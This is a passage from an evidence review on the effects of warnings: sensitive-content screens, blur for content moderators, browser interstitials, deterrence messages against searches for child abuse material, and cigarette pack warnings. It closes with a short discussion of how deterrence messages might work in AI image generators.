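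To check whether the cautions raised anxiety only by making people expect something unpleasant, the researchers compared the participants in each group who believed that unpleasant pictures lay underneath. Those who had seen the cautions still became more anxious, by about 1.3 points on a questionnaire scored from 6 to 24, while the others' anxiety did not change. The experiment can't separate the effect of the words from that of the blur, because the grey panels had neither.

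In the last experiment, the researchers used pictures again but gave participants no choice about seeing them. They showed 20 unpleasant images to 220 people. For half of them, a screen appeared for five seconds before each image. The other half saw the images without screens, along with some geometric shapes to make the task equally long. Both groups became much more anxious and more negative, and the screens made no detectable difference to the increase.

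The team measured the strength of the evidence for no difference with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. The anxiety results were about six times more likely if the screens had no effect than if they made anxiety worse. For negative feelings, the ratio was only about two to one, and if anything people felt worse after a screen. There was no sign that the screens helped on either measure.

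Overall, the screens made people feel worse before they saw a picture but didn't change how they felt once they saw it, which is also what the trigger-warning experiments found. The conditions were artificial, since people on Instagram don't usually stare at a blur for five seconds and then see the picture whether they want to or not. Consent forms had also warned all participants about graphic images, so even those who saw no screens had some warning. That would shrink any benefit of a further warning, but probably wouldn't hide a large one.

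### What people gain by leaving the cover on

Seeing screens alone raised anxiety by 0.39 standard deviations. In a separate experiment that forced people to view the pictures, anxiety rose by roughly 1.3 standard deviations on the same kind of measure. The comparison across experiments is rough, but a person who leaves a disturbing picture covered probably avoids most of the distress and has only a small rise in anxiety.

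The results from the mock feed seem to contradict this. People who lifted every screen did not end up significantly more anxious than people who left some in place. The share of screens a person lifted correlated only weakly with the rise in their anxiety (r = 0.14), accounting for about 2% of the variation.

These results do not show that leaving the images covered is pointless. Nearly everyone in the mock feed saw at least one unpleasant picture, so the experiment mostly compared people who saw many with people who saw fewer. People also chose how many to see. If those who could tolerate the pictures kept lifting screens and sensitive people stopped early, the two groups could look alike at the end even if stopping had helped a great deal. Separating the effect of stopping from differences in tolerance would require randomly assigning how many pictures people see.

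Some of the diary keepers who avoided content with warnings weren't interested in it. They would probably have skipped the article or video without a warning, so they gained little from one. Others avoided particular subjects, such as animal cruelty or death, and a few found the material overwhelming or wrong for their mood.

People see a photograph before they can decide to scroll past it, so a line of text beside it comes too late for someone who can't bear to look at injured animals. A blur lets that person choose first, which is the best argument for blurring pictures by default. For the same reason, the uncover rate is a poor measure of whether a screen works. A screen that 85% of people lift could still be valuable if the other 15% include the people the picture would hurt most. The evidence on symptoms gives no sign that they do, but a depression questionnaire wouldn't identify someone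 who has just lost a dog.

Some users do value the choice. *Understanding Social Media Users' Perceptions of Trigger and Content Warnings* interviewed 15 regular social media users and found that they generally liked warnings, though they understood and used them in different ways. In the self-harm survey, 88% wanted more control over what they saw, but respondents were almost evenly split on whether the existing restrictions made social media safer.

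A blur does much less for the person in the picture, because other people decide whether to look. If strangers treated a fabricated sexual video of a real woman as participants treated the mock feed, a blur would prevent roughly three in ten views. The share could be lower, because the feed used unpleasant pictures and people may well be keener to uncover sexual ones.

### Blur that stays on while someone looks

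Content moderators can't scroll past upsetting posts. They assess about 700 to 2,000 difficult posts a day, according to Lewitzka and colleagues, and many report anxiety, depression and PTSD symptoms. Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey, although a survey of moderators found that access to these tools varies. Removing detail or colour is meant to make images less upsetting, since colour tends to increase emotional arousal and much of an image's emotional effect comes from wounds and faces.

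A moderator has to see enough of a picture to judge it. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) asked how little information a reviewer needs to identify an objectionable image correctly, and tested this by having online workers classify blurred images. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) notes that a blurred image often lacks the information a moderator needs to understand it.

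*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), by Google researchers Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, reports a trial with working moderators, who reviewed unaltered images for two weeks and then either grey images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Positive feelings rose with grey images and fell with blurred ones, and negative feelings did not change with either. Moderators found the blur frustrating to work with.

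Das and colleagues compared six groups of people doing mock moderation. One group saw unblurred images and two saw images with a fixed blur. The other three could control the blur by clicking, hovering over part of the image or moving a slider. People with the slider reported more positive feelings afterwards than people who saw unblurred images, while people with a fixed blur reported about the same as the unblurred group. The benefit may have come from controlling the blur rather than from seeing less.

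*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) points out weaknesses in this evidence. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's moderators had already worked with normal images, so they could compare the two versions and may have expected the new one to help. The blur group was also small. Lewitzka and colleagues therefore ran two experiments of their own and measured intrusive memories, which the earlier studies had not done. Such memories are a common symptom of PTSD and can help to keep it going.

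In the first experiment, 309 American online workers were randomly assigned to see the same 32 images in normal, grey or blurred form. Most of the images showed disturbing things such as dead bodies, torture and animal abuse. Participants learned a set of rules modelled on Facebook's and decided whether each image broke one. They rated their mood and anxiety before and after. They then spent five minutes on a reading task, like the one Sanson et al. used, that measured how often the images came back to them.

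Neither blur nor grey helped. All three groups felt worse afterwards, by similar amounts. According to the Bayes factors, the mood and anxiety results were roughly 17 to 25 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did. The number of intrusive memories did not differ significantly either, but the blur group had about 1.4 times as many as the group with normal images, with an interval from 0.94 to 2.12. Any reduction in intrusive memories from blur was therefore probably small, while an increase could be substantial. The experiment was large enough to detect a small-to-medium effect but could have missed a very small improvement in mood.

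Real moderators can often choose how they see images, so in the second experiment Lewitzka and colleagues let 365 people pick. About 70% chose unmodified images, 16% chose grey and 14% chose blur. Half of those who chose unmodified images said they wanted to make accurate decisions. People who picked a modified format mostly hoped it would make the images less graphic or upsetting.

The people who chose grey or blur became about as anxious as the others and had about as many intrusive memories (8.8 on average, against 9.2), which they rated as more distressing (d = 0.31). Their negative feelings rose slightly less, but the interval for the difference included zero. Still, most of them believed their choice had helped. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their format 2.95 for reducing the impact of the images, while people who chose unmodified images rated theirs 1.73. A survey that asked moderators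 only for such ratings would have made the tools look effective.

The second experiment doesn't necessarily show that blurring failed. People who choose a blur are probably already more sensitive, as Lewitzka and colleagues acknowledge, so if they ended up no more anxious than everyone else, the blur may have protected them. The first experiment found no benefit, and it is the better guide because it randomly assigned what each person saw.

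The conflict with Das and colleagues' results is harder to resolve. Lewitzka and colleagues applied one fixed format to every image, and even in their second experiment participants chose only once. Das and colleagues' slider let people adjust each image as they went. In both studies, people who saw images with a fixed blur felt no better than people who saw normal images. Control over each image remains the most promising feature, but the evidence for it is a rise in positive feelings straight after the task, which may partly reflect participants' expectation that the slider would help.

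### Why hiding detail may not help

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people fill in what a picture leaves out. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may imagine a corpse when the person is only asleep, or mistake a dark puddle in a grey photograph for blood. Research on memory has found that people sometimes come to believe that imagined events happened, so an imagined wound might upset them much as a visible one would. The effort of imagining could also link the picture to other memories and make it more likely to come back later.

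In the first experiment, people who saw blurred images rated their effort to imagine the missing details at 3.76 out of 4, and people who saw grey images rated their effort to imagine the colours at 2.80. But the two questions covered different things, and the researchers concede that they can't show that imagination caused the distress. In the second experiment, people who had viewed modified images had less clear pictures in their minds afterwards than people who had viewed unmodified ones, so imagination made up only some of the missing detail.

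A simpler explanation is that the blur did not hide much. Participants needed to be able to judge the images, so the researchers first asked 22 people to describe blurred versions. When someone couldn't tell what an image showed, the researchers replaced it or changed the strength of the blur. The final images had a mild blur of 10% to 20%. In the main experiment, all three groups recognised almost all of the 14 clearest violations, with averages between 13.4 and 13.6.

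Once a person can tell that a picture shows a dead body, they know the most upsetting thing about it, so hiding the texture of the skin may make little difference. Imagination and a weak blur could both have contributed to the result, because the researchers did not check separately whether their blur had hidden wounds, blood or facial expressions.

The participants also differed from professional moderators. Only about 6% had any moderation experience, and each participant saw 32 still images in about half an hour. Moderators see far more, often under time pressure, including videos and material too extreme to show in an experiment. A small benefit or the extra intrusive memories might build up over months of such work.

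A blur light enough for moderators to work with may be too light to protect them, and a heavier one would stop them from doing their job. Ordinary viewers don't have to judge the picture, so a company can hide it completely and show a few words instead. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that a brief description added no anxiety, although a detailed one did.

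## Interstitials that stop a click

A blur covers a picture already in someone's feed, while an interstitial usually appears earlier, after a person clicks a link or submits a search. Companies use some interstitials to protect people from what they are about to see and others to stop people who are about to harm somebody else.

People can overlook a contextual warning and carry on as before, but an interstitial stops them until they act. An interstitial could therefore change what people do even if nobody reads it.

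### Beside the link or in the way

Kaiser and colleagues compared contextual warnings with interstitials in a laboratory study of 40 Princeton students. Each student had to find four facts through Google, such as the political party of Taiwan's premier. The researchers named two websites for each fact, and students could switch from the first to the second for any reason. In two of the four rounds, a browser extension warned that the first site contained disinformation. Half the students saw each type of warning.

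The students clicked past the contextual warning in 33 of 40 cases and past the interstitial in 18 of 40. Interviews afterwards showed that the contextual warning did so badly because most students missed it or its text. Of the 20 students who had one next to their search results, four noticed nothing and nine saw the red icon but not the text. All 13 clicked through both times. Every student shown the interstitial noticed it.

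Earlier research on browser security had found a similar gap. A 2008 experiment that Kaiser and colleagues cite tested warnings about phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. About 79% of participants turned back at interstitials, compared with 13% at contextual warnings.

The laboratory study was small and counted each student twice. The students used a researcher's computer while a researcher watched, and one who clicked through both interstitials said he was focused on finishing and would probably have acted differently elsewhere. But the gap is large and the security research is consistent with it, so a company that puts a line of text beside harmful content should expect many people to miss it.

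### The message or the nuisance

People can turn back at an interstitial without understanding what it warns about. Seven of the 20 students who saw one took it for a warning about a virus or some other threat and went back without reading it. Another student tried to return to the flagged site after realising the warning was about disinformation, not malware.

Kaiser and colleagues then tested whether the message mattered, using a simulated search engine and 238 online workers in the United States. Of the eight interstitials they designed, four explained the problem in black text on white, and four were red and threatening. The starkest had a skull and crossbones and the words "This website is dangerous". After each round with a warning, the workers answered questions about what the warning meant and whether they thought the site might harm them. An algorithm gradually showed the highest-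 and lowest-scoring designs to more people, so the researchers could compare the extremes without recruiting a much larger sample.

The workers clicked through 16% of the interstitials. They visited a second source in 86% of the rounds with a warning and in 19% of the rounds without one. The choice of design made no detectable difference. Among liberal participants, the skull design averaged −1.94 on a scale of understanding from −2 to 2, because almost none of them realised it was about false information. The clearest design averaged 1.41. Yet 85% of liberals visited a second source after seeing the skull design, and 87% did after seeing the clearest one. Conservatives, analysed separately, behaved similarly.

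Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the interstitials worked mainly through friction, the nuisance of dealing with the screen. Their results fit that explanation, but they also fit the possibility that the skull frightened people away and the clear message persuaded them. The study did not include an interstitial with a "continue" button and no warning, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

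The workers also lost very little by going back. Three of the eight search results contained the answer, and workers earned a bonus for getting all the answers right. Someone who wants to watch a particular video has no such substitute, so 16% is probably far too low an estimate of how often they would click through, as the high uncover rates for blurred images suggest.

### Browser warnings and habituation

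If interstitials work by adding friction, they may stop working once people learn to click through quickly. Web browsers offer a good test of this because their makers have shown interstitials for years and can measure how people respond.

Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to real users. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through SSL warnings more often. A browser shows one when it can't confirm that the connection to a site is private, which may mean that someone is intercepting it or only that the site's owner let a certificate expire. People clicked through a third of these in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome, the latter according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013).

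Akhawe and Felt suggested that either people were ignoring valid warnings in Chrome, which would explain the figure, or the browser was "annoying users with invalid warnings" and possibly tiring them out. The second explanation describes a form of habituation, in which people stop noticing or heeding a warning they have seen many times.

False alarms make habituation worse, because people learn that nothing happens when they click through. Suppose a browser shows someone 100 SSL warnings over several years, and only one of the connections is under attack. Always clicking through would expose that person to one attack, but always obeying would block 99 harmless sites. Ignoring the warnings therefore seems sensible, and it may be a habit by the time the attack comes. In Kaiser and colleagues' laboratory study, seven students said they distrusted the warnings because of earlier false alarms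 or overly strict site blockers, for example at school.

The browser figures do not measure habituation directly, because they compare different warnings rather than one person's repeated encounters with the same warning. The gap between Firefox and Chrome also suggests that design matters, since both browsers were warning people about the same kind of problem. To investigate that gap, Almuhimedi, Consolvo and colleagues tested six experimental warnings in Chrome, which varied in images, style and the number of steps needed to continue, and recorded 130,754 displays.

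Google later redesigned the warning. According to SecurityWeek, the team cut the technical terms, made the "Back to safety" button stand out and moved the link to continue into a section called "Advanced". The share of people who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in a controlled experiment and from 37% to 62% in general use. People's understanding of the warning barely improved.

This is the best evidence that an interstitial can change behaviour without teaching users anything. However, the researchers worried that some users who might have a good reason to continue would not notice the "Advanced" button. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, note that earlier work suggests many people still do not understand browser warnings, even though better designs have persuaded more people to heed them.

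Redesigning or rotating a warning may slow habituation, which also affects health warnings on cigarette packs. But repetition does not always weaken a message. Kaiser and colleagues cite an experiment in which fact-check warnings lowered belief in false stories after people had seen them several times, but not after one exposure. The risk of habituation is greatest when most warnings are irrelevant. If a platform put an interstitial in front of every AI-generated image, most would interrupt people for harmless pictures, and people would probably click just as quickly through the one in front of a scam.

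### Messages for people about to do wrong

A deterrence message is a warning aimed at someone about to do something harmful or illegal. It can reach a person who is about to make, find or share a fabricated sexual video, unlike a blur over the video.

Most of the evidence concerns child sexual abuse material. Researchers can't offer people illegal images to see who accepts, so a team led by Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, built a honeypot, a fake site that serves as bait. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime-prevention programmes, describes how it worked.

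The team ran a working bodybuilding website called GetFit, advertised it on social media to young Australian men, and placed fake advertisements for pornography sites on it. Men who clicked one were randomly assigned to go straight to the fake site's entrance page or to see a full-screen warning first. The researchers counted how many clicked "enter" on the entrance page, which only produced a notice that the site was down for maintenance. The men did not know they were in an experiment, so they felt no pressure to go along with it. Such pressure may have raised the uncover rates for blurred images.

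The team used this method in three randomised trials. The first and most recent advertised "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger and served as a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. CrimeSolutions reports the first, and *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent. The second trial, which the team describes in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman.

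| What the fake site offered | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter, warned |
|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" pornography (2017–2019) | 73% | 48% (message about arrest) |
| Free pornography in return for a sexual image of a woman (2019–2020) | 60% | 43% (text), 38% (text and animation) |
| "Barely legal" pornography (published 2024) | about 75% | 35% to 47% (three messages) |

Every trial had a randomly assigned control group that saw no warning, so the trials are the strongest evidence that deterrence messages work. The effects are also large compared with any in the research on trigger warnings, but the estimates are imprecise. The upload trial had 102 men in the control group and 177 who saw the text warning, and the 17-point gap between the groups has a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 29 points. The animation, which showed a man uploading an image and then being arrested, lowered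 the figure by another five points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Prichard and colleagues report their 2024 results as odds ratios, which can make an effect sound bigger than it is. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 73 of 100 unwarned men try to enter, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7. If 35 of 100 warned men try, the odds are 35 to 65, or about 0.54. The ratio of the two is about 5, which matches the 5.02 the researchers found for a message about legal consequences. The number of men trying to enter fell by about half, though an odds ratio of 5 could be misread as a drop of four-fifths.

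The other two messages in that trial pointed men towards therapeutic help and also worked, with odds ratios of 4.06 and 3.05. Adding a picture did not make the messages more effective.

Friction could explain these results too, since the warned men had to get past one more screen than the control group. The first trial partly tests this, because it compared four messages with the same layout. Two were legal warnings that mentioned police tracking and arrest. The other two warned of harm, one to the viewer, who might become aroused by children, and the other to the women shown, who might suffer lasting distress. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the legal messages reduced access most, while the harm messages had smaller effects that were not statistically reliable. If the extra click explained the whole effect, the harm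 messages should have worked equally well. With about 100 men in each group, this evidence is only suggestive.

The trials recorded one decision about one site. Trying to enter a site that asks for a woman's picture is also very different from uploading one. Some of the men who turned back may have looked for pornography elsewhere.

### The same kind of message on real websites

Pornhub has shown British users a warning since February 2021 when they search for terms it associates with child sexual abuse. In March 2022 it added reThink, a scripted chatbot that offered to connect these users with Stop It Now, a confidential helpline. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times by the end of the study in 2023. It led to 1,656 requests for more information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, or about one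 visit for every 5,700 displays. The helpline also identified 68 calls and chats that the messages had probably prompted.

Searches for the flagged terms fell as a share of all searches over the period, and Scanlan and colleagues conclude that the project reduced them. But the data begin several months after the first warning, so there is no baseline from before it. There was also no control group, and searches might have fallen for other reasons.

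In July 2023, Pornhub switched the chatbot off for about four weeks but kept the written warning, which allows a rough test of what the chatbot added. Flagged searches were 0.080% of all searches in July 2022, with the chatbot on, and 0.088% a year later, with it off. That rise is consistent with the chatbot deterring searches. But the share was 0.101% in July 2021, before the chatbot existed, so something else had probably lowered it as well.

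Scanlan and colleagues also report that almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, which they describe as possible desistance. Without an unwarned group, we cannot tell how many of those people would have made only one such search anyway. The project's effect faded, most clearly after the first three months. The researchers suggest that many apparently new sessions came from people who had seen the message before, and that habituation may have played a part.

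Google ran a better-controlled study on its own search engine. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined a February 2025 change to the panel shown above results for these searches. The old panel mainly told people how to report abuse material. The new one emphasised the consequences of looking for it and linked to services that help people stop. Unlike an interstitial, the panel does not block the page, but Google filters abuse material from the results below it.

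The researchers used difference-in-differences. They measured how often people searched again for abuse material in the same session, before and after nine countries received the new panel, and compared the change with the change over the same weeks in countries that never had a panel. This estimates the redesign's effect, as long as the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Repeat searching fell by 3.8 percentage points more where the panel changed, with an interval from 2.6 to 5.0. About 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to help.

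The 3.8-point figure measures the benefit of a new message over an old one, not over having no message. The researchers had only about three weeks of data from before the change. News of a former politician's arrest in Denmark, one of the comparison countries, also distorted the data for two of the later weeks by sending curious people to Google.

The largest study took place on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, which people reach through the anonymity network Tor. Ahmia blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 terms and shows a warning page instead. Over 140 days in 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues recorded about 3.1 million blocked searches, and users clicked a link to help on 12.44% of the warnings.

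For the second half of that period, they replaced the old page with a rotating set of nine messages, eight persuasive and one neutral, that all linked to an anonymous self-help programme. On seven of the days, the site chose the message at random for each search. The neutral message was clicked 12.17% of the time, and all eight persuasive ones did better. The most effective emphasised that searching adds to the harm children suffer. Its odds of being clicked were 1.76 times those of the neutral message, so it was clicked roughly one time in five. Because the site randomised the messages, the wording must have caused these differences. The layout probably mattered too, since even the neutral message was clicked more often than the old page (8.73%).

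The Ahmia study had no group that saw an empty page without a warning, so it can't show whether warnings reduce searching. The new messages did not reduce the share of searches that triggered a warning. Ahmia counts searches, not people, so some of the clicks may have come from the same person. A click also doesn't show that anyone completed the programme.

The rates of clicking for help differ enormously between the three sites, but they are not comparable. Ahmia gives people little else to click on, while Google shows other results and Pornhub shows other videos. Google also counted sessions, and the figure of 490 covers only visits that came through the chatbot. A help link may reach more people when it is the main thing on the page.

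### People who go somewhere else

None of these studies could follow people after they left the platform. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that Google's records can't be used to distinguish someone who gave up after reading the message from someone who closed the page and opened a Tor browser. If most people kept searching elsewhere, the messages would have done more to protect the platforms' reputations than to protect children.

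Some evidence suggests that not everyone did. Scanlan and colleagues found that people who began a visit to Pornhub with a flagged search usually stayed after the warning and watched the site's legal videos. In Google's study, traffic to helplines rose in all five countries that supplied usable data, by about one extra website visitor a day in Ireland and 33 in the United Kingdom. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by Protect Children, the Finnish charity that runs the self-help programme, includes a survey of more than 6,000 people who searched for abuse material. Among those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on or changed their behaviour. People can easily claim to have reflected, and the survey can't show how many stopped.

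### Why offenders turn back when curious viewers do not

A blur and the barrier a man meets after clicking a honeypot advertisement both take a second to get past. They differ mainly in what happens to people who continue.

Looking at a gruesome picture out of curiosity is legal, and a caution about disturbing content warns only that the picture may upset the viewer. By contrast, someone looking for child abuse material risks arrest and the loss of their job and family. The honeypot results suggest that a reminder of these risks works, particularly for men who had not thought much about them.

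Interstitials can also stop a click by making people feel exposed. A message triggered by a particular search shows people that the site has recognised what they are looking for. Some callers to Stop It Now panicked after a single warning, afraid that they were on a watch list or that the site had reported them to the police. Uncovering a blurred photograph does not cause a similar fear.

The threat has to be believable, though. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that Tor users know they are hard to trace, which may be why a message about harm to children did better on Ahmia than messages about the law. The Ahmia messages also had a different aim from the honeypot's, since the researchers counted clicks through to help rather than decisions to stop.

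An offer of help gives people an alternative to continuing, much as the second website did in Kaiser and colleagues' experiments. A caution on a blurred image rarely does. But fear of exposure can keep people from seeking help. Cahill, Cubitt and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reported desistance and help-seeking approaches of child sexual offenders on the darknet*, found that some offenders viewed treatment positively but thought it raised their risk of detection, and swapped advice on how to get treatment without being detected. A message that relies on the threat of arrest therefore needs to make clear that the service is confidential. The service also has to be open when people want to use it. Use of the reThink chatbot peaked at about 10 p.m., an hour after the helpline closed on the days it stayed open latest.

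The difference between offenders and curious viewers is smaller than the percentages make it look. A blur that most people lift still keeps some viewers away, and in the honeypot trials more than a third of the warned men still tried to enter. Determined offenders may be the hardest to deter. On Pornhub, a small number of sessions triggered repeated warnings with no sign of slowing down, and Umbach and colleagues cite a review that found such messages work best on people in the early stages of exploring this material.

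### AI image generators and chatbots

There seems to be no published trial of a deterrence message inside an AI image generator or a general-purpose chatbot, but pressure to use these messages is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, argues in *Growing up in the online world* that too many protections place the burden on children, and that the law should require deterrence messages across platforms, triggered at the moment of risk.

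The closest evidence is the honeypot trial on uploading pictures of women, because its participants were in a similar position to someone who asks a generator to undress a classmate. That person has a particular victim in mind and an easy tool, and may not have considered that it could be a crime. A warning then might well stop some people. But the trial's warning referred only to images of people who look under 18, so we can learn little from it about how to word a message about adult women.

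An image generator also differs from a search engine because the company can refuse to make the image. The refusal itself prevents that picture, so the benefit of any message shown with it would depend on what the person does next: give up, reword the request to get round the filter, or seek help. The company can easily count reworded requests, as Google counted repeat searches, but it can't easily count people who switch to another tool. Someone who runs an openly available image model on their own computer may never see a message.

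A company would take a much bigger risk by showing the message without refusing the request. Between 35% and 48% of the warned men in the honeypot trials tried to continue. If users of an image generator did the same, they would get a finished image of a real person. The trials support adding a deterrence message to a refusal, but not replacing the refusal with a click-through page.

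## What cigarette warnings show about changing behaviour

Cigarette packs are the best-studied case of a warning that people see many times a day. The warning has to change a habit, whereas the trials of deterrence messages recorded one decision about one website. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a 2016 meta-analysis of smoking experiments, estimates that someone who smokes a pack a day may see the warning 7,300 times a year. The United States first required warnings on packs in 1966, Canada introduced the first full-colour pictures in 2001, and by 2021 more than 120 countries required pictures.

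Nearly all of this research compares picture warnings with text warnings, so it measures what a picture adds to text and provides little evidence on whether a warning works better than none. Tobacco in Australia's *Evidence about effects of health warnings*, a review by Cancer Council Victoria, reports that text-only warnings made people more aware of smoking-related diseases and may have led some to change how they smoked. In the studies comparing the two, small text warnings had less effect than picture warnings, and they are the closest match to the line of text that chatbot makers display.

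### What pictures add to text

The 2016 meta-analysis pooled 37 experiments with 33,613 people in 16 countries. Picture warnings did better than text warnings on 12 of 17 outcomes. The table lists ten of the 17, with the differences measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Pictures compared with text (d) |
|---|---|
| Thinking about the warning's content | 1.70 higher |
| Attracting attention | 0.79 higher |
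| Fear, disgust and other negative feelings | 0.54 higher |
| Intention to quit | 0.54 higher |
| Believability | 0.15 higher |
| Craving for a cigarette | 0.08 lower |
| Perceived likelihood of harm | no reliable difference (0.02) |
| Confidence in being able to quit | no reliable difference (0.01) |
| Remembering the warning's text | no reliable difference (−0.03) |
| Annoyance | 0.50 higher |

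The fourth outcome without a reliable difference was how long people took to respond after seeing a warning. Pictures did worse only on reactance, the irritation people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom. This irritation could lead smokers to dismiss the warning, but the experiments didn't test whether it made anyone less likely to quit.

People in the 37 experiments saw the warnings in a laboratory or on a computer screen, never on smokers' own packs. In 36 of the experiments, researchers questioned them only immediately afterwards. Only one experiment measured smoking itself. It found no change, but with 56 participants it was too small to detect a modest one.

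The measured advantage of picture warnings over text also depended on the design of the experiment. People who saw both kinds of warning rated pictures as far more motivating (d = 1.37), but the gap was much smaller when separate groups each saw one kind (d = 0.51). Smokers in a given country normally see one kind, so the smaller figure is probably closer to the real effect. A company that shows users two draft warnings side by side and asks which works better is likely to overestimate the difference in the same way.

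### Thinking about a risk without raising the estimate of it

*Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Some Risk Appraisals But Not Risk Beliefs* (Noar, Rohde and colleagues, 2020) pooled 57 studies with 42,854 people to test whether warnings work by teaching people that something is more dangerous than they thought.

Picture warnings made people think much more about the risks of smoking than text warnings did (d = 1.27), though this estimate comes from only five samples and its interval runs from 0.30 to 2.24. Pictures also made people feel more fear, disgust or sadness (d = 0.60, from 45 samples). But they had almost no effect on how likely people thought smoking was to harm them (d = 0.03, from 16 samples), and the upper end of the interval was only 0.07. They also had no reliable effect on how serious people thought the diseases were, although only three samples measured that.

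Noar and colleagues consider several explanations for why picture warnings did not raise perceived risk more than text warnings did. Pack warnings state that smoking causes a disease, but not how likely smokers are to get it. Smokers might already rate the risk as high as the scale allows, but the average ratings left room to rise. Fear and annoyance might cancel each other out, since one study linked fear to higher perceived risk and annoyance to lower perceived risk. Text warnings might also raise perceived risk as much as pictures do.

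The researchers conclude that pictures work mainly by stirring up feelings and reminding smokers of the danger as they take out a cigarette. Trigger warnings and sensitive-content screens also stir up feelings, but the extra anxiety seemed to do no good. A smoker who feels afraid can put the cigarette back, whereas someone waiting for a film of a car crash can do nothing useful with the fear. The subject of the picture also matters. In one study that Noar and colleagues cite, upsetting images unrelated to smoking worked less well than relevant ones.

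### Two trials on smokers' own cigarettes

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, compared picture and text warnings among 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. Participants brought in an eight-day supply of cigarettes each week, and staff stuck the warnings on the packs. Over four weeks, 40% of smokers given picture warnings tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% of those given text warnings. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking.

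For every 17 smokers who got picture warnings, about one more tried to quit, and for every 53, about one more went a week without smoking. The second difference is uncertain, with an interval from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The picture group also reported more fear and more conversations about the warnings, but both groups gave the same average estimate of how likely smoking was to harm them (3.4 out of 5). UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior* reports a follow-up analysis, which concluded that the pictures worked because they were upsetting and memorable.

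Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) ran a smaller and longer trial in San Diego, described in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*. The 357 participants were daily smokers who were not ready to quit. They bought cigarettes from the study's website, which delivered them in one of three packs: the usual American pack, an olive pack with a large Australian picture warning, or an otherwise blank olive pack with the American text warning.

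Smokers given packs with picture warnings thought about quitting more often than those given their usual packs, and enjoyed their cigarettes less. Blank packs changed neither, so removing the branding wasn't enough to have these effects. But after three months, all three groups were smoking about two fewer cigarettes a day than before, and saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference between them. About 5.5% of the picture group and 4.7% of the usual-pack group had not smoked for 30 days.

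| | Brewer and colleagues | Strong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 2,149 adults, about a quarter of whom had tried to quit in the past month | 357 daily smokers who were not ready to quit |
| Length | Four weeks | Three months |
| Comparison | Text warning on the side of their own pack | Usual American pack, or blank pack with text |
| Measure of smoking | Self-reported quit attempts and a week without smoking | Cigarettes smoked, 30 days without smoking, saliva tests |
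| Difference in smoking | Small increase in quitting | None detected |

The differences in the table explain much of the apparent conflict between the trials. A reminder is more likely to get someone to quit if they already half want to, as many of Brewer and colleagues' volunteers probably did. A day without cigarettes is also an easier target than 30 days or a lasting cut in consumption. Brewer and colleagues relied on what smokers told them, and those who guessed the study's purpose might have exaggerated. Strong and colleagues avoided that problem by using saliva tests, although only two-thirds of participants gave both samples.

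Strong and colleagues' trial probably also understated the effect of the pictures. Participants could still buy ordinary packs in shops and got roughly half their cigarettes outside the study. Everyone received regular text messages asking how often they thought about the effects of smoking on their health. Such questions can act as a warning, and concern about health rose in all three groups.

Sample size matters most, because a trial with about 117 people per group can't reliably detect the difference that Brewer and colleagues found. At their rates, roughly seven people would have stopped smoking for a week in one group and four in the other. Strong and colleagues' interval for the odds ratio of quitting runs from 0.32 to 3.79, which includes Brewer and colleagues' 1.53. The smaller trial does make a large effect on consumption unlikely, since its interval excludes a cut of more than about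 two cigarettes a day compared with the usual pack.

Brewer and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to whether pictures prompt attempts to quit. The other trial helps show how far an increase in thoughts of quitting can be trusted. If the trials had measured only intentions, the pictures would have looked successful in both.

Neither trial isolates the effect of the picture. Brewer and colleagues moved the warning from the side of the pack to the top half of the front and back, so its size and position may account for part of the gain. They also left out the number of the national quitline, a phone service for people who want to stop smoking. They suspect including it would have increased the effect, because fear fades quickly unless people can act on it at once.

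### Smokers who hid the pack

In the San Diego trial, the clearest change in behaviour was that more smokers in the picture group hid their packs, which does not protect their lungs. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (Pierce, Kealey and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of this group who hid their packs at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57% within four weeks. It stayed at about that level until the trial stopped supplying the packs, then returned to normal within a month. Hiding did not increase significantly in the other two groups.

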